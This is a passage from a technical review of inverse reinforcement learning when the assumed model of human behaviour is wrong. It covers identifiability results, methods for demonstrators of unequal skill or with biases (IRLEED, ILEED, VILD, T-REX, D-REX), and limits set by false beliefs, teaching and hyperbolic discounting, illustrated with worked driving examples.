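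The theorem for transition probabilities is similar. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, someone who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other three directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three movements to the right, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, and both give the opposite rewards for movements to the left. Trying to step right then earns 1 on average under either reward, so a demonstrator behaves identically under both. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second. An observer who wrongly believes that the ground is firm will see the demonstrator go right and conclude that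 straight steps to the right are good, even if the demonstrator dislikes them.

These guarantees fail because they must hold even in the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break them. The reversal in the driver's example needed a reward of 200 to explain a preference worth 1, and a prior that favours small rewards would make such a large reward unlikely. Restricting the reward can also help, because a wrong γ doesn't change which policies are optimal if only one transition in the environment has a reward. Ghosal and colleagues' myopic demonstrators are a practical example of a wrong discount rate. Their rewards were just four numbers between −1 and 1, and calibrating β removed some of the damage.

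Still, the observer is likely to be wrong about γ. Skalse and Abate note that researchers' estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

Skalse and Abate also prove that neither softmax model guarantees a small error in the reward when the observed behaviour differs only slightly from the model's prediction. At β = 1, a driver who prefers the highway by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the river road by the same amount takes the highway 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference. Requiring the reward to have a fixed length does not solve this, because two rewards of that length can consist almost entirely of the same potential shaping and differ only in a tiny part that affects choices. The driver would lose only 0.01 per trip by taking the wrong road, but the STARC metric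 treats this as the largest possible error because it compares the loss with everything at stake in the environment, which is also only 0.01.

### Bounds on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that, in the worst case, a small bias in behaviour can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model if the log-likelihood is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

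The reasoning takes two steps. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's actual choices and those the assumed model would predict from the true reward. With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward with the highest average log-likelihood, which can exceed that of the true reward by at most D. If the log-likelihood is strongly concave, it must also exceed it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. Therefore

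(distance between inferred and true reward)² ≤ 2D / c.

Suppose a driver with β = 1 gets a reward from the highway that is 1 higher than from the alternative, and so takes the highway 73% of the time. For the same rewards, an observer who assumes β = 2 predicts 88%. The KL divergence D between the actual and predicted choices is 0.083. To match the 73%, the observer infers a reward difference of 0.5 instead of 1, an error of 0.5. This is within the bound of √(2D/c) = 0.63, where c = 0.42 is the minimum curvature of the observer's expected log loss between the inferred and true differences.

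Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by this kind of distance. The error of 0.5 affects only the scale and would not mislead a planner, while inferring a preference of 0.01 in the wrong direction gives an error of just 0.02. They also object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give an example in which it fails.

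Even when the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If the observer assumes β = 10 and the options differ by 1, c is at most 0.0045. A divergence of 0.01 would then allow an error of about 2, twice the actual difference between the options.

Hong and colleagues extend their bound to wrong transition probabilities and discount rates, which seems to contradict the results about arbitrarily small errors in both. The difference is that the bound requires strong concavity. If the observer allows every possible reward, c is zero, because potential shaping leaves the likelihood unchanged. The bound therefore applies only if the observer has already ruled out potential shaping, for example by assuming that the reward depends on a few known features. The worst cases in Skalse and Abate's proofs rely on potential shaping.

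Hong and colleagues tested their conclusions in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated demonstrators and data from ten people. The results supported the link between a more accurate behavioural model and a more accurate inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan had found the same link in simulations in 2021. According to Skalse and Abate, that study confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

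## Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

When demonstrations come from several people of unequal skill, a single β will be wrong for some of them. Suppose an expert driver with β = 3 and a novice with β = 0.5 have the same reward. The observer sees the expert make one choice of road and the novice make another.

| | Expert's choice | Novice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage of the better road | 1 | 3 |
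| Share of good choices | 95% | 82% |
| Log-odds of the better road | 3 | 1.5 |
| Advantage inferred with a shared β of 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

An observer who assumes that both drivers have the same β concludes that the first choice matters twice as much as the second, when it matters only a third as much. Changing the shared β would leave the ratio at 2:1. If a new route gained the first advantage but lost the second, the observer would recommend it, expecting a gain of 1.5, but the drivers would lose 2. More data wouldn't expose the mistake, because the wrong reward reproduces both shares exactly.

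The reversal happens only because the two drivers face different choices. If both drivers faced both choices equally often, 79% of their pooled decisions would be good on the first choice and 91% on the second. The second would then correctly look more important, but only 1.75 times as important instead of three times.

### What a separate β for each person adds

Giving each driver a separate β doesn't help if they never face the same choice, since the observer then has two log-odds and four unknowns. Suppose the novice also faces the first choice and takes the better road 62% of the time, for log-odds of 0.5. The expert's log-odds for that choice are 3, so the expert's β is six times the novice's. The observer needs the expert's record only for this ratio, and can infer from the novice's log-odds on the two choices, 0.5 and 1.5, that the second matters three times as much as the first.

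This holds generally for demonstrators who share a reward, a discount factor and an environment. In the Boltzmann model they also share Q*, so one person's log-odds in every state are a fixed multiple of another's. In the causal entropy model the soft values depend on β, so the argument is different. The first person's full policy determines β₁r up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Multiplying by β₂/β₁ gives β₂r, which determines the second person's policy. That policy can therefore reveal only the ratio β₂/β₁. It does reveal the ratio unless everyone chooses uniformly at random, because two different multiples of the same reward give the same policy only if the reward makes no difference to any choice.

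At the fork with five worthless actions, a causal entropy demonstrator takes the rewarded action 35% of the time with β = 1 and 60% of the time with β = 2. The log-odds are −0.61 and 0.39, and their ratio is meaningless as a measure of skill. Adding ln 5 to each, to account for the five worthless actions, gives 1 and 2, so the second demonstrator is twice as skilled.

The scale of the reward still can't be separated from the group's overall skill. Unlike differences in skill, differences in discount rate among demonstrators would provide more information about the reward.

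A mixed group can still be useful when data are limited. If only the expert reaches a third choice, the skill ratio lets the observer compare it with the novice's choices. People of different skill are also informative about different things. When both βs are known, the Fisher information per choice is:

| True advantage | Expert (β = 3) | Novice (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

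The expert almost never errs when the advantage is 3, so one of the novice's choices provides about 34 times as much information about the size of that advantage as one of the expert's. For the smaller advantage, the expert's choices are about seven times as informative as the novice's. With only a few trips per person, the estimates of skill will be noisy, but a hierarchical prior like Choi and Kim's could be extended to pull each person's β towards the group's.

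### Known limits on people's losses

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), less skilled demonstrators narrow down the reward. The observer knows which demonstrator is optimal and, for every other demonstrator i, a limit ξᵢ on how much value their policy loses compared with the optimal one from any starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The other demonstrators don't have to follow softmax or any other particular rule.

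An observer who watches only an optimal demonstrator can't tell how large any avoided loss is. For the flawless driver, the town centre could be worth −1.01 or −1,000. Suppose the observer also watches an amateur who turns into town on 12% of visits to the junction, and knows that the amateur loses at most 0.24 on average from there. The turn can then be worse than the best action by at most 0.24/0.12 = 2, so if the other rewards are known, the town centre's reward lies between −3 and −1.

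Poiani and colleagues prove this for whole policies. Each action that the optimal expert never takes contributes the value it loses times the discounted number of times the amateur is expected to take it, and these contributions must sum to at most ξᵢ. An amateur who behaves exactly like the expert therefore adds no information, and neither does a limit above 1/(1 − γ), since no policy can lose more than that. The most useful amateurs act very differently from the expert but lose little value by doing so.

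The result depends on knowing ξᵢ in units of reward. If the observer had to infer this limit from the amateur's behaviour, they could explain any large loss by supposing that the amateur is worse. The same knowledge would help with softmax demonstrators, because it limits the scale of the reward, which a β estimated from the choices alone does not. The novice in the first example errs on 18% of the choices worth 3. An observer who knew that these errors reduce the reward by at most 0.6 per choice on average could conclude that the advantage is at most 3.3, and therefore that the novice's β is at least 0.46.

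The extra precision requires more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the set of possible rewards in this setting is at least as hard as with one expert. It can be much harder if the amateurs take some actions rarely, because the observer needs accurate estimates of those small probabilities to apply the limits. Sampling all states and actions equally often is nearly optimal when every ξᵢ is at most the smallest of these probabilities.

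### A β and a bias for each person

People may also disagree about the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for this with a method called IRLEED. Demonstrator i has skill βᵢ and pursues the reward (θ + εᵢ)·f, where f lists the features, θ holds the shared weights and εᵢ is a personal bias. Each person follows the causal entropy model for that reward. The method repeats three steps:

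1. Calculate each person's policy from the current θ, εᵢ and βᵢ.
2. Subtract the average features of that policy from those of the person's demonstrations, which gives a difference Δᵢ.
3. Move θ in the direction Σ βᵢΔᵢ, each εᵢ in the direction βᵢΔᵢ, and each βᵢ by an amount proportional to (θ + εᵢ)·Δᵢ.

More skilled people therefore have more influence on the shared weights. A person's skill parameter, βᵢ, rises when their demonstrations earn more reward, as that person perceives it, than the model predicted.

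The observer has to know who provided each demonstration, but not how skilled each person is. The demonstrations don't determine the shared reward, because the likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). With five people and ten features, behaviour determines at most 50 numbers, but the model has 65 parameters. For example, setting θ to zero and attributing each person's behaviour to a personal bias would fit perfectly. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but they acknowledge that other values do too and don't guarantee that their method finds the true one.

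The neural-network version includes a penalty on the squared size of the biases to discourage such solutions. For the choice on which the expert's log-odds are 3 and the novice's are 0.5, one explanation is equal skill, with biases of +1.25 and −1.25 around a shared advantage of 1.75. Another is a sixfold difference in skill with no bias. The penalty favours the second explanation, so the fitted model tends to represent a difference in how much people care as a difference in skill.

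The penalty doesn't fix the scale either. Halving θ and all the biases while doubling every β leaves the likelihood unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter of its value. IRLEED has no normalisation, such as a fixed length for θ, so the scale depends on the starting values, the learning rates and when the fitting stops. In the grid experiments, the researchers fitted θ to convergence, then updated the biases and βs, and ran this cycle twice. Fitting θ first lets the shared reward explain as much of the demonstrations as it can before the biases and βs are updated.

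A bias that all demonstrators share can't be removed, because it looks like part of the shared reward. The grid experiments avoided this problem by drawing each person's bias independently from a distribution centred on zero. They covered 121 combinations of typical skill and bias, with five demonstrators providing 40 trajectories each. On average, IRLEED did 30.3% better than maximum-entropy learning on the pooled demonstrations, a baseline whose policy can earn only the demonstrators' average reward. The improvement was greatest when the biases were large and the βs high, so much of it seems to come from modelling bias. The researchers didn't test the simpler remedy of keeping the pooled reward and planning with a higher β.

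They also simulated two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three demonstrators each. The baselines were inverse soft Q-learning, which fits one set of action values to everyone, and ILEED, an earlier method that estimates skill without modelling bias. These are the scores without further practice in the environment, with the best demonstrator's score set to 1:

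| Task | Demonstrators' flaws | Average demonstrator | Soft Q-learning | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Noise and bias | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Pole | Bias only | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Landing | Noise and bias | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Landing | Bias only | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases, but these demonstrators could have done much better. In the first row, the best one scored 260, compared with 500 for a flawless demonstrator.

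IRLEED didn't beat its demonstrators on Atari games. The researchers combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players, whose screenshots differed in colour and timing from the simulator's. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Q\*bert, ahead of both baselines, but the program's recordings averaged 1,285 and 14,760, and the human players scored higher still. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IRLEED performed better than soft Q-learning when given a mixture of one expert and two partly trained demonstrators, but worse than when it learned from the expert alone.

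### Skill as a share of good actions

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (ILEED; Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) learns a policy rather than a reward. For discrete actions, it replaces β with a weight w between 0 and 1. A demonstrator follows the best policy with probability w and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random, so how serious an error is doesn't affect its probability. The driver who misreads the signs on 12% of visits, whatever is at stake, would have w = 0.76 if the best policy always goes straight on. The weight can also depend on the state, so one person can be good at parking and another at motorway driving.

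This model has its own version of the scale confound. If two drivers take the highway on 60% and 70% of mornings, the best policy could be to take it always, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, or 75% of the time, with weights of 0.4 and 0.8. Only the ratio of the weights is the same in both cases. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique if the observer already knows which abilities each state requires and these requirements overlap so much that changing everyone's weight in one state would worsen the fit in others.

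ILEED can beat its best demonstrator by combining different people's strengths. The researchers joined three small grid tasks into one and used three demonstrators, each an expert at a different task. On the other two tasks, each demonstrator followed the expert policy only some of the time and otherwise acted at random.

| Expert actions on the other two tasks | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
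| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

When the best demonstrator was good at everything, ILEED did slightly worse than relying on that demonstrator alone would have. But that would require knowing who the best demonstrator was. On an obstacle course where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, ILEED scored 0.91, while ordinary imitation of everyone's pooled demonstrations scored 0.18.

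The estimates of skill also agreed with an outside measure, chess ratings. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and estimated each group's weight from endgames with only kings and pawns. The estimates rose steadily from 0.921 for the lowest-rated group to 0.933 for the highest. This supports the ranking of the groups, but the small differences show that such weights are a poor measure of how far apart players are in skill.

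Random actions poorly describe people who make the same mistakes, so *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an unknown bad policy that all demonstrators share. Each person's record is a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and skill is the share of state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy. The paper's method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. Pairs that come disproportionately from more skilled people are probably good. The method uses the resulting scores to re-estimate each person's share of optimal pairs, then repeats the process.

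LEOS-IL needs people to differ in skill. Otherwise their records would all have the same distribution, and the classifier would have no difference to learn. The observer also has to ask an expert about at least one pair, because behaviour alone can't show which of the two policies is the good one. Shares of 0.8 and 0.3 fit the records exactly as well as shares of 0.2 and 0.7 with the two policies swapped.

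A program then practises in the environment and learns to maximise these scores in place of a reward. In one set of tests, the share of optimal pairs ranged from 5% to 15% across demonstrators, and the final policies performed about as well as those of methods trained only on the optimal pairs. A program can therefore learn to do much better than any of its demonstrators if they all occasionally do the right thing and go wrong in similar ways. However, the guarantee that the scores are correct holds only if the shares are right, and the method has to estimate them from the same data.

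### Skill as steadiness of hand

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) deals with continuous actions such as steering. It assumes that all demonstrators intend the same good action but carry it out with Gaussian noise, which has a smaller variance for more skilled demonstrators. The method infers the intended actions, the variances and a maximum-entropy reward together. It requires a record of who gave each demonstration and a learner that can practise in the environment, but no ratings of the demonstrators.

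VILD's variance is closely related to β. If missing the best action by a distance x lowers the value by cx²/2, the softmax rule gives Gaussian errors with variance 1/(βc). A Boltzmann driver therefore steers more precisely where c is large, such as on a narrow bridge. A driver in VILD has the same variance everywhere, so the model describes a driver with unsteady hands better than a careless one.

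Tangkaratt and colleagues penalize very large variances, which would make every demonstration compatible with almost any reward. They also draw more training data from demonstrators with small estimated variances. In their experiments, the demonstrators were ten noisy versions of one trained policy on simulated robots.

| Robot, Gaussian noise | Best earlier method | VILD, equal sampling | VILD, more data from skilled demonstrators |
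|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,244 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| Ant | 1,417 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Walker2d | 1,795 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid | 4,274 | 4,840 | 3,781 |

Concentrating on the skilled demonstrators accounted for most of the improvement on the first three robots but made the results worse on the humanoid. Ranking the demonstrators by their estimated variances was accurate, but the estimates themselves were less accurate for the least skilled.

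VILD tries to recover the policy the demonstrators intended, so it can in principle outperform even the best demonstrator if that person's errors are also random. It can't correct a mistaken intention that all the demonstrators share.

### When most demonstrations are good

One person's skill can also vary from action to action. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives every observed action its own β in the Boltzmann likelihood. Each β lies between 0 and 1, and the prior puts most of them near 1 but allows a few to be close to 0. The upper limit also fixes β's scale by defining a reliable choice as one with β = 1.

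The method alternates between estimating how reliable each action is under the current reward and updating the reward using Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk, with less weight on unreliable actions. This prevents a few serious mistakes from ruling out the true reward. For example, if two options differ in value by 5, the probability of choosing the worse one is 0.7% at β = 1 and 38% at β = 0.1.

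For this to work, the prior on β needs a long tail. Zheng and colleagues write β = exp(−g²) and give g a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off slowly. A Gaussian would make very low reliability so improbable that a serious mistake would still affect the inferred reward. In simulated grid worlds, each trajectory had a single β, around 0.1 for a tenth of the trajectories and around 0.9 for the rest. The Laplace version recovered the reward better than both the Gaussian version and ordinary Bayesian inference with a fixed β.

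They also used over 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. About 10% of the training trips were made by empty taxis or were obvious detours. The method was better than the other two at predicting ordinary passenger trips and at detecting the empty taxis. But the driver of an empty taxi is looking for customers and may be doing it expertly, so the low β for those trips reflects a different goal, not necessarily less skill.

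The observer must know in advance that most demonstrations are reliable. If novices produced most of them and made similar mistakes, the method could learn a reward that fits the novices' habits and classify the experts as unreliable. When most demonstrations are reliable, an optimal planner using the learned reward can avoid errors that even the best demonstrators make, but the improvement over them is small because they already act near-optimally.

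### Rankings in place of a skill model

If someone can rank the demonstrations, the observer doesn't need to model anyone's skill. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward under which better-ranked demonstrations earn more. The probability that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i is

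exp(Jⱼ) / [exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)],

where J is the total reward of a demonstration. This is the softmax rule with β = 1, but it now describes the judge who ranks the demonstrations, so the demonstrators can be as bad as they like.

An observer can use a ranking of demonstrations to learn how to improve on the best one. If three trips take 40, 30 and 25 minutes and a judge ranks them in that order from worst to best, the observer can infer that shorter trips are better and plan a 20-minute route that nobody demonstrated. This works only if the pattern continues beyond the demonstrations, and it may not. For example, a passenger who prefers a brisk driver to a slow one may not want a reckless one.

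In tests on eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations per game, recorded at different stages of a program's training. It scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games, and more than twice as high in four.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

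A program can score well even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of better games poorly, and the program succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Hero, the reward extrapolated so badly that the program scored nothing.

T-REX can learn from an imperfect ranking. In Hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations by watching videos, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, it beat the best human in three of five games.

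*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a judge to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, trains a program to copy the demonstrator, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions. It ranks the less noisy runs above the noisier ones and passes the ranking to T-REX. The observer has to assume that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the copy worse.

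They also give a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrators' average. The demonstrators must fall short of the best possible return by more than

ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature count between the learned policy and the optimal one. (The absolute weights on the features must add up to at most 1.) With γ = 0.9 and a reward error of 0.05, the demonstrators must fall short by more than 1 even if ε_Φ is zero. Poor demonstrators are thus easier to beat, provided that the observer can still learn an accurate reward from them.

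Rankings improve accuracy because each comparison rules out some candidate rewards. Brown and colleagues calculate that seven comparisons would remove 99% of the ambiguity in a linear reward if each cut the remaining set at random. Real comparisons are less informative because noisy copies of one demonstrator tend to differ in similar ways.

In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX often did much better than its demonstrator. Its assumption about noise can fail when the demonstrator has a consistent false belief. The driver in the earlier example cares only about time but wrongly thinks the direct route is usually jammed, and so takes the river road on six mornings in ten. Random noise moves the copy towards taking each route half the time, which makes its average trip shorter. D-REX would still rank these noisier trips as worse and learn to prefer the river road.

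## Errors that a single skill parameter does not describe

Both softmax models assume that errors are random and that worse errors are rarer. Neither assumption fits the driver who wrongly thinks the direct route is usually jammed and so takes the river road on 60% of mornings. If this driver has β = 1, raising it to 3 without correcting the belief would increase the share to 77%, so more skill makes the mistake more common. An observer who had an accurate map and knew that the driver cared only about time would estimate β as zero, the lowest value the model allows, even though the driver chooses with some care.

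Fitting β can still reduce the damage from some biases, as Ghosal and colleagues found, but it can't correct for the direction of an error. Richer behavioural models can, but each adds another unknown, and a different reward can often explain the same choices.

### A driver with a false map

Suppose a driver with β = 1 can take the highway or a shortcut over a drawbridge. The bridge is open to cars half the time. The shortcut is then better than the highway by 2, and otherwise it is worse by 2, so the two roads are equally good on average. Yet the driver takes the shortcut on 73% of mornings, which means that it seems better by 1. The driver may think the bridge is open 75% of the time, or may know the true odds and enjoy the shortcut by 1. If p is the believed chance that the bridge is open and e is the enjoyment, every combination with

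e = 3 − 4p

fits the choices equally well. A driver with a false belief would benefit from better information, but one who enjoys the shortcut would not. IRLEED's personal biases, which change the reward, would represent the false belief as enjoyment. The observer could separate the two explanations by watching what the driver does when a sign shows that the bridge is open. A driver who cares only about time would then take the shortcut 88% of the time, and one who also enjoys it would take it 95% of the time.

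Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the demonstrator's believed transition probabilities together, using the causal entropy model with β fixed at 1. They acknowledge that a high reward and falsely optimistic beliefs can have the same effect on behaviour. To limit this ambiguity, they add a prior, with strength λ, that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions are probable. If the bridge was open on 50 of 100 recorded trips, the prior favours the true probability of 50% over a belief of 75% by about 1,300 to 1 at λ = 0.5, but by only 1.01 to 1 at λ = 0.001.

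With this prior, the observer can't detect the false belief in the example. Every p fits the choices if e changes with it, so any positive λ makes the true odds the most probable belief, and the observer concludes that the driver enjoys the shortcut. The observer can detect a false belief only by restricting the reward, for example by ruling out enjoyment. The choices then pull the estimate of p towards 75% and the prior pulls it back towards 50%, so the estimate depends on λ.

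Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ on a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward that depended only on the state and 100 recordings of an expert walking to one corner. At λ = 0.001, the fitted beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and the method placed high rewards far from the true goal. At λ = 0.5 and λ = 10, it inferred fewer impossible moves and placed high rewards close to the goal. But the expert was not given false beliefs, so the test favoured the assumption that beliefs are accurate. The researchers leave priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

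### A feature the demonstrator overlooks

People can also know how the world works and still neglect part of what they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

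They model this with a separate skill parameter for each feature. The probability of a path τ is proportional to

exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(τ) ),

where fᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. The demonstrations determine only the products βᵢθᵢ. A single β would leave the ratios between the weights intact, but separate βs lose them too, so the demonstrations reveal only whether the person likes or dislikes each feature. If a product is zero, they don't reveal even that.

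Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot name the features it is uncertain about and request new demonstrations. To find these features, the robot compares how much each feature varies across the existing demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a demonstrator does or doesn't optimise it. A language model filters out features that people would probably consider irrelevant. When the robot fits the reward, it assigns a high β to the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β to them in the old ones. The researchers assumed these values and tuned them in simulation. A person who hears the request but still overlooks the laptop would appear not to care about it.

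Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real robot arm. The table shows how much their demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, measured by the paths it selected:

| What the robot did before asking | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed the task as it currently understood it | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

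Much of the improvement came from changing the βs. When the researchers fitted the demonstrations from the last row without different weights, the reward was 0.017 worse. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. So knowing what people had attended to seems to have mattered at least as much as how they changed their movements.

The study also doesn't show that the robot can distinguish indifference from inattention. The researchers told the participants to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one.

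### Demonstrations meant to teach

Someone who knows an observer is watching may choose an unusual path to communicate their goal. Suppose a driver going to the museum can turn north or east, and both are equally good. A driver going to the stadium turns east 88% of the time. If the observer initially considers both destinations equally likely, a turn north raises the probability of the museum to 81%, and a turn east lowers it to 36%. A driver who wants to show that they are going to the museum should therefore turn north.

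*Showing versus Doing* models such a teacher by making the probability of a path proportional to a power of the observer's belief in the true reward after seeing that path. (An October 2026 posting appears to be a repost of the 2016 paper, since it has the same title and authors and cites nothing later.) With a power of 1, the driver turns north 69% of the time. This helps an observer who is only trying to infer the destination, even one who doesn't know that the driver is teaching. Their average belief that the driver is going to the museum rises from 58% to 67%. But an observer who already knows the destination and wants to learn which road the driver prefers will infer a preference of 0.80 for the northern road, although the driver has no preference.

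People do teach this way. In the paper's first experiment, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who had to show a partner where the goal was chose the more revealing approach on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach it. In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid on which some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. Teachers walked over more kinds of safe tile and often looped between them, but earned about as many points as the others.

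When the researchers fitted the ordinary Boltzmann model to the second experiment, teachers often appeared less skilled than people who were simply doing the task. The best-fitting β was lower for teachers in four of the eight arrangements of safe and dangerous colours, and in one of these it was 3.3 for teachers and 50 for the others. The teaching model fitted the teachers better, which suggests that their detours were not random errors.

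A standard maximum-likelihood method still recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, but the researchers did not allow it to assign positive rewards to the coloured tiles. Without that restriction, it might have explained the loops by assigning positive rewards to certain colours. An observer who models teaching explicitly could avoid this mistake, but would have to know whether the person is teaching, how strongly, and which alternative rewards the person wants to rule out.

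### Plans that change with time

A person's preferences can also shift as a reward or cost gets closer. Many behavioural studies find that people discount hyperbolically, so a delay of t steps divides a reward by 1 + kt, where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership and k = 1. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. Going home is worth 0.

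Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. What a person does depends on how they deal with this reversal:

| Planner | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to the original plan | Joins | Exercises |
| Naïve: doesn't expect to change their mind | Joins | Goes home |
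| Sophisticated: foresees the change | Goes home | – |

An observer who assumes ordinary discounting might conclude that a naïve person enjoys paying for memberships. A higher skill parameter β wouldn't help this person, because it makes the same sequence of choices more certain.

Even an observer who knows the type of planner and the discounting can't determine which plan would be best under ordinary discounting. Suppose joining brings 14 instead of costing 1, exercising costs 46, and going home after joining costs 30. With hyperbolic discounting, the differences between the options at each point are the same as before, so naïve and sophisticated people behave as they did. But a planner with ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9 would join and exercise under the original rewards, for a total of 8.9. Under the new rewards, the same plan is worth −3.1, so this planner would stay home.

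Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general for tasks with a limited number of steps in which at least one action affects the next state. For every reward in such a task, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under ordinary discounting, unless the relative weight the person gives to the next step equals γ. That weight is 0.5 in the gym example, but setting γ = 0.5 doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two forms of discounting still differ over longer delays, which matter in other environments.

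### Any behaviour fits any reward

Each of these models allows one specific kind of error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who assumes nothing about how people turn rewards into behaviour. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person has a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy π in every situation but doesn't know R or p. A planner and reward fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.
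2. Every reward fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude absurd ones. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying p to R produces π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than π. For example, the person might have no preferences and a planner that always returns π, or might get a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes.
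4. The negated reward also fits. If planner p pursues R, a planner that does the opposite of what p would do for any reward produces the same policy from −R. This explanation is about as simple as the original.
5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

The fourth step extends the scale confound to negative numbers. In the causal entropy model, reversing the signs of both the reward and β reverses the sign of every soft value and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, the probabilities stay the same only if the planner also takes the minimum over later actions instead of the maximum. A driver who reliably gets to work early could therefore hate arriving early and consistently fail to avoid it. Both softmax models exclude this explanation only by assuming that β is positive.

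Watching the person in more environments can't help, because the argument holds even when the observer knows the person's policy for every situation. Caution isn't enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that for any plan an assistant might follow, some possible reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The argument is weakest at the fifth step, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify the exact size of many biases, such as how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, so a person's policy may not contain all the information needed to choose one explanation. But if the shortest program that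 produces human behaviour applies a realistic planner to a realistic reward, the absurd explanations might be no simpler than the reasonable one.

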